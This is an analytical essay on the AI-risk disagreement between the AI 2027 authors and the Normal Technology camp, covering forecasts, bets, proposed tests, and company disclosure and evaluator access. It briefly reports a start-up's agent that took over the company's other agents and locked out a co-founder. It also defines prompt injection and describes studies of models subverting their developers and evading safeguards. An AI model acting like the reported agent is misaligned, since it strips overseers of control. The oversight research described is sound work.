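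Besides timing, the groups disagreed about whether advanced systems would tend to develop goals that endanger people. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would give a system reasons to take resources from humans. Sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely, and compared it to expecting people to go to the trouble of hunting down every last cockroach. Someone convinced that capability would rise sharply within a year of reaching the human level could still share the sceptics' view of what the system would do. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people can withhold power from a capable system, which is a claim about control rather than speed.

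### Different standards of evidence

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about matters more basic than AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, thought a disaster would require a long series of things to go wrong, and distrusted untested theories. The concerned participants started from what humans had done to other large mammals, thought survival would require a long series of things to go right, and gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humans would vanish after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would remain safe alongside something cleverer than themselves.

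Judging by the crux scores for questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind among the people it already trusted. For the median sceptic, a change among superforecasters scored 1.15% of the maximum, and one among alignment researchers scored zero. For the median concerned participant, those figures were 0.43% and 2.43%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants weren't simply planning to follow their friends, because if people whose reasoning they respected had changed their minds by 2030, there would probably be a good reason for it. Even so, if trusted colleagues are all waiting for each other to change their minds first, the disagreement may last a long time.

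The researchers give less direct evidence for this explanation than for the others. They inferred it from what participants wrote and said, and did not separately test how each person reasons about other subjects. Studying how the same people argue about another subject, such as nuclear power, could show whether the difference extends beyond AI.

### Field's survey of AI experts

The sceptics in the collaboration had spent weeks reading about AI risk, which most people in the field have not done. For the 2025 survey *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control.

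Field found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who were least worried tended to know the least about such concepts.

This finding is compatible with the collaboration's, although it seems to revive the explanation that the collaboration counted against. Many experts may be unworried because they have never looked into the question, while superforecasters who have spent 80 hours on it remain unworried for other reasons. The survey also can't show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read about it. In the collaboration, people who had been taught the concept and could explain it accurately moved their estimates from 0.10% to 0.12%, so better communication alone would probably not make many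 committed sceptics worried.

### How far the answers can be trusted

None of these studies reliably measures what people in general think. The collaboration chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap partly reflects who was invited. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, recommended many of the concerned participants, and the sceptics had volunteered for a forecasting tournament and done well in it. Neither group included the best-known public critics. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer Field's survey.

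In a group of 11, one or two people can change the median considerably. The researchers found that many of their questions could not be reliably ranked against each other. Final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so people within each group disagreed greatly.

Some answers changed when people thought for longer. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said two increasingly deadly AI disasters would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. Some participants may have decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

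All three studies also predate the AI systems of 2026. The collaboration took place just after the release of GPT-4, before AI agents had broken into a company and before METR had reported that AI was speeding up its own development. Many of the participants would probably give different forecasts today, though not necessarily in the way they predicted. In 2023 the concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks several of them had lowered those estimates because policymakers were paying attention.

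## Joint statements, bets and agreed tests

Two years after the adversarial collaboration, some of the best-known writers on each side got together on their own and published a list of things they all believed.

### How the joint article came about

In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They hoped to find questions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then wrote a draft based on his conversations with both sides, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until each was satisfied. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

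Much of the joint statement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", which the authors define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI automates one part of research, another part will limit the pace, so progress will accelerate "but not dramatically so". They also agree that if a company built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. The two camps disagree about whether this will happen.

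All the authors think that current AI systems are often misaligned in ways that tests miss. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. In particular, they think current systems should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Even the two who don't expect one think it could be catastrophic.

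The two groups still disagree about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the pace events happen there. The *AI 2027* team sees current systems as its forerunners and expects today's unreliability to disappear, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer, and think people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

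### Whether there is a middle ground

While the joint article was being prepared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a position between the two camps is surprisingly hard to find. They regard each camp's position as a complete view of how technology changes society, and think that anyone who mixes the two risks contradicting themselves. When the *AI 2027* authors asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025. The *AI 2027* authors then asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered the lack of a detailed scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other view.

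The joint article is compatible with this because it isn't a compromise. Two theories can make the same predictions about a few years for different reasons, then make different predictions about what follows. Their shared predictions are therefore poor evidence about which theory is right, even if all of them come true. The authors recognised this problem and said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures before either arrived.

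Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against blending the two theories is reasonable, but it is too strong when applied to beliefs. Someone who can't decide between the theories can give each a 50% chance and prepare for both without contradiction.

Agreement has been harder to reach on automated AI research. According to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, CSET's report *When AI Builds AI* describes a closed workshop where participants tried and failed to agree on what to expect from such research. They concluded that this automation was a major source of potential strategic surprise.

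### The shared predictions a year later

| Shared prediction | Evidence by early December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Holding, and early |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | METR thinks Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI | In doubt |
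| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Open, but one side may have left the agreement |
| In early 2029, AI still won't discover new science independently | AI systems have solved long-standing mathematical problems | Probably wrong for mathematics |
| AI might still be unreliable at simple errands at the end of 2029 | Shopping agents have become useful to some consumers | Open |

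The prediction about benchmarks was very safe, since the authors said only that this was possible. The one about science was bolder. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that one of the company's recent models began producing groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A defender of the prediction could reply that people chose the problems, so the work wasn't independent, or that mathematics needs no experiments. Either reply would keep the prediction correct by interpreting it more narrowly than most readers would have.

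The agreement about 2029 depended on its timing. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland then had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and said they accepted the point "only barely". When *AI 2027* came out seven months earlier, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. They had just moved their dates later when they agreed with the other camp, and they have since moved them earlier again.

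### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A useful advance statement specifies an observable event, a date, a measure that both sides accept, and how much the result would change the person's belief. Without the last part, someone can see the event happen on time and still leave their belief unchanged.

Narayanan came close to making such a statement in an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She asked him to imagine that by 2025 or 2026 there was a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special set-up, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be a "big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. After GPT-4, people had expected such assistants within a week, but developers ran into poor reliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection,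 in which hidden instructions on a web page take control of an agent. If developers overcame all of these problems in a year or two, he would want to understand how.

With less than a month left, his test has probably not been met, though the gap has narrowed. Mowshowitz wrote in November that shopping agents were becoming helpful to ordinary consumers and that their use had grown 80-fold in three months from a tiny base. But shopping is only one of an assistant's jobs, and such growth doesn't show that the agents are reliable. He also relayed a start-up's report that its agent, running on one of OpenAI's newest models, had taken over the company's other agents and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them.

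The test is hard to score because it has no agreed measure. Narayanan alone judges whether the assistant works "well enough that you'd want to use it", and he might reasonably want more from an assistant than most people do. A firmer version could give the same assistant 200 errands from ordinary users on ordinary websites and require it to finish 190 without correction or unauthorised spending.

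He also never said how big a "big shift" would be. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to the view that AI will transform society quickly, and thought such an assistant had a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if that view is right and a 10% chance if it's wrong. Seeing one by then would raise his estimate to about 36%. Not seeing one should lower it to about 6%. It should also lower the estimate of someone on Cotra's side who accepted the same likelihoods, though people often mention only the result that would count against their opponents.

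Narayanan offered other tests in the same conversation. A reliable assistant would convince him even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. If a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox, he could see a case for some kind of pause, provided attackers couldn't switch to open models. Cotra also asked what he would think if outsiders could see AI systems inside the leading companies rising to the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. He called that "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views.

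### A sample test of research acceleration

People testing whether AI is speeding up its own development have to choose their method before they know the result. Otherwise, they could pick an analysis that supports almost any view. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimated speedup of 1.9 times ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

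Even the choice of starting date can change the measured pace of progress. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. The pace was about 15 points a year measured from August and about 20 measured from October.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also need more than a rising index. Recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis, so the test should measure how far people are still needed. It could have these terms:

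- **Hypothesis.** By the end of 2029, AI will do enough AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people.
- **Period.** Calendar 2027, with a public result by 31 March 2028.
- **Pace.** Independent evaluators compare each leading company's gains on a capability index, including unreleased models, with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They publish the tasks, the curve and the rule for adding harder tasks before the year begins.
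- **Autonomy.** The evaluators pick 100 research projects at random at each company, and count those that AI completed after people had done no more than set the goal.
- **Strong result.** At one company or more, the pace is at least three times the old one and AI completed at least half the projects alone.
- **Weak result.** The pace is below 1.5 times the old one at every company.
- **Middle result.** Anything else.

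A factor of three is the top of the range that METR found plausible for 2026, so reaching it would suggest that the speed-up had grown rather than just continued. The index could use the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This method puts many benchmarks on one scale without assuming how ability grows over time, and it can detect rapid accelerations.

Each side then states its beliefs. Suppose both agree that a strong, middle or weak result would have probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 if it's false. The likelihood ratios are 5, 0.875 and 0.3.

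| Belief in the hypothesis | Before | After a strong result | After a middle result | After a weak result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried observer | 50% | 83% | 47% | 23% |
| Sceptical observer | 10% | 36% | 9% | 3% |

A strong result would leave the two sides slightly further apart in percentage points, as with some of the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. It would still be useful, because a sceptic whose estimate rises from 10% to 36% has good reason to accept many precautions that did not seem worthwhile before.

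The main weakness is timing, because if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, a result in March 2028 could come after the event. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that an acceleration appears in capability trends only after a company has built the improved model. It proposes a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which summarises how well an agent does on an optimisation problem and can be applied to real research problems as well as benchmarks. Evaluators could publish such measurements every quarter as an early warning and leave the full comparison for the end of the year.

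### What bets add

A bet discourages people from exaggerating their confidence and requires them to write down terms. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet lists ten tasks, including writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing Pulitzer-calibre books. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

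We can infer much more about Brundage's beliefs than Marcus's from those odds. Brundage is risking ten dollars to win one, so the bet has a positive expected value for him only if he is at least 91% sure of eight successes. Marcus comes out ahead on average at any lower probability, so he could have taken the bet while thinking AI would probably succeed. Because the money goes to charity, either man might also have accepted poor odds for the sake of a public argument.

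The wager is still open. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and Brundage can miss only two tasks overall. AI has made striking progress on formal proof. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But he also thinks AI systems are still "remarkably bad" at writing, so Brundage probably needs a discovery that the judges will accept. They could easily disagree about whether the Riemann proof qualifies, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, a human mathematician shares the credit, and the two bettors could disagree about what "little" involvement means.

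Betting on catastrophe is harder, because nobody can collect afterwards. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a worried person receives $100 today and promises to repay $130 in three years if there has been no catastrophe. If an ordinary loan would cost them $115, the deal makes sense on average only if they put the chance of catastrophe at about 11.5% or more, since 0.885 × 130 is about 115. But they might accept because they need the money, and the sceptic has to trust them to repay. Small sums are also a poor guide to how people would behave with their careers or savings at stake.

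Bets are therefore most useful for questions like the sample test, where both people will be around to see the answer. They still have to get evidence that both would accept, and most of it belongs to the companies.

### Evidence that both sides could use

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Who could distort it | Dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required public indicators | How fast companies improve their models, and how much research AI does | Companies, by changing what they count | Whether AI is speeding up its own development |
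| Text prediction by base models | Progress in the first stage of training | Companies, by choosing the text or moving effort to later stages | Whether the gains go deeper than better tools and practice |
| Evaluators inside companies | How unreleased models behave, and whether safeguards catch them | Companies, through scope and redactions; evaluators who fear losing access | Whether AI systems tend to work against their developers |

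OpenAI argued for public indicators in September, saying that people can't debate AI properly unless they understand how it drives research inside the laboratories. It then published figures showing that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, as Mink reported in the newsletter The Rundown, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customers' prices. That spending roughly quadrupled by October, without a matching rise in the company's index scores. Spending is easy to publish but also easy to inflate, since a company can change its prices or urge its staff to use more agents. Regulators would learn more from index scores for unreleased models, growth in computing power and the number of projects AI completed alone.

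Companies can share a lot when they choose to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the report. In a later exercise, in November, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and METR admitted, according to Infobae, that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. The earlier exercise looked for misaligned behaviour, while the later one touched on how to build better models, which is more valuable to a rival.

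A legal requirement to disclose could also remove an obstacle that remains even when a company is willing to publish. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law makes it risky for the company to publish an important figure that was missing from its prospectus.

Pachocki's proposal concerns the base model, which is what a company has after pretraining and before it teaches the model to follow instructions or reason at length. The model reads a text it hasn't seen and assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

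log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI gives log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. He didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

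One problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 with a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both total 200 when multiplied, so the models predict the passage equally well, though the first appears better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft's base model uses OpenAI's tokens, and with OpenAI's permission he reported the model's score on the same text as 0.819, which Mowshowitz accepts as a direct comparison.

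The text used in the test is a bigger concern. OpenAI used its internal code, which other companies can't normally see. If AI writes a growing share of that code and the company keeps adding it to the test, the test may become easier for AI. Limits on perplexity would also encourage companies to put their effort into later training, which this measure doesn't cover. An independent body would have to choose a secret text and run the test itself.

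Even then, the score would show that models were improving but not why. Pachocki attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and less to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of the latest models. METR reached nearly the opposite view about Anthropic. Both could be right, since they are describing different companies, but a perplexity score alone couldn't show whether they are.

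Outside evaluators could look for causes. In September Sam Altman pledged to give some of them the same access as employees, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

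Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether training rewards models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which is less than it had asked for. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains.

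Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the structure makes it easy to hide things. They have a grievance but also know the company from the inside.

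These projects could produce good evidence about propensity, which the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said they had seen little of. They won't show how much AI is speeding up research, because none of the four groups has that task. Anthropic may be better placed to measure it. Its co-founder McCandlish said, in a statement that ETV Bharat printed, that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised. If those evaluators measured research acceleration by a method published in advance, they could run the sample test. They could also look for the signs that Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind. He supports that kind of access, and asked why anyone would campaign for tougher measures before securing it.

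### Debate or written exchange

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing debate with written exchange on AI risk, so the evidence consists of a few cases. The public letters between Alexander and Pinker did not change either man's view much. Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar experience with Alexander's long written reply to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters, but they had meant people with tools and training, and had explained this at length in the essay. They concluded that a point-by-point rebuttal would also talk past him.

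They prefer moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. In these conversations, people can clear up misunderstandings immediately, and they are more willing to ask a stupid question if someone will edit the recording before publication. They lose that reassurance in a live debate in front of an audience, though a good moderator can still help them clear up misunderstandings. On the podcast Bankless, the host asked Kokotajlo to respond to Narayanan's claim that AI was spreading slowly, and Kokotajlo agreed that so far it was.

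Cotra's conversation with Narayanan supports their preference. She kept changing her hypothetical until he named evidence that would change his view, which is difficult to do in an essay. But neither of them defined "big shift", and an editor of a written text might have asked for a number. The joint article combined the two methods, conversations followed by months of shared redrafting. It produced more agreement than the letters did, but its authors already respected each other and wrote about the years on which they differed least.
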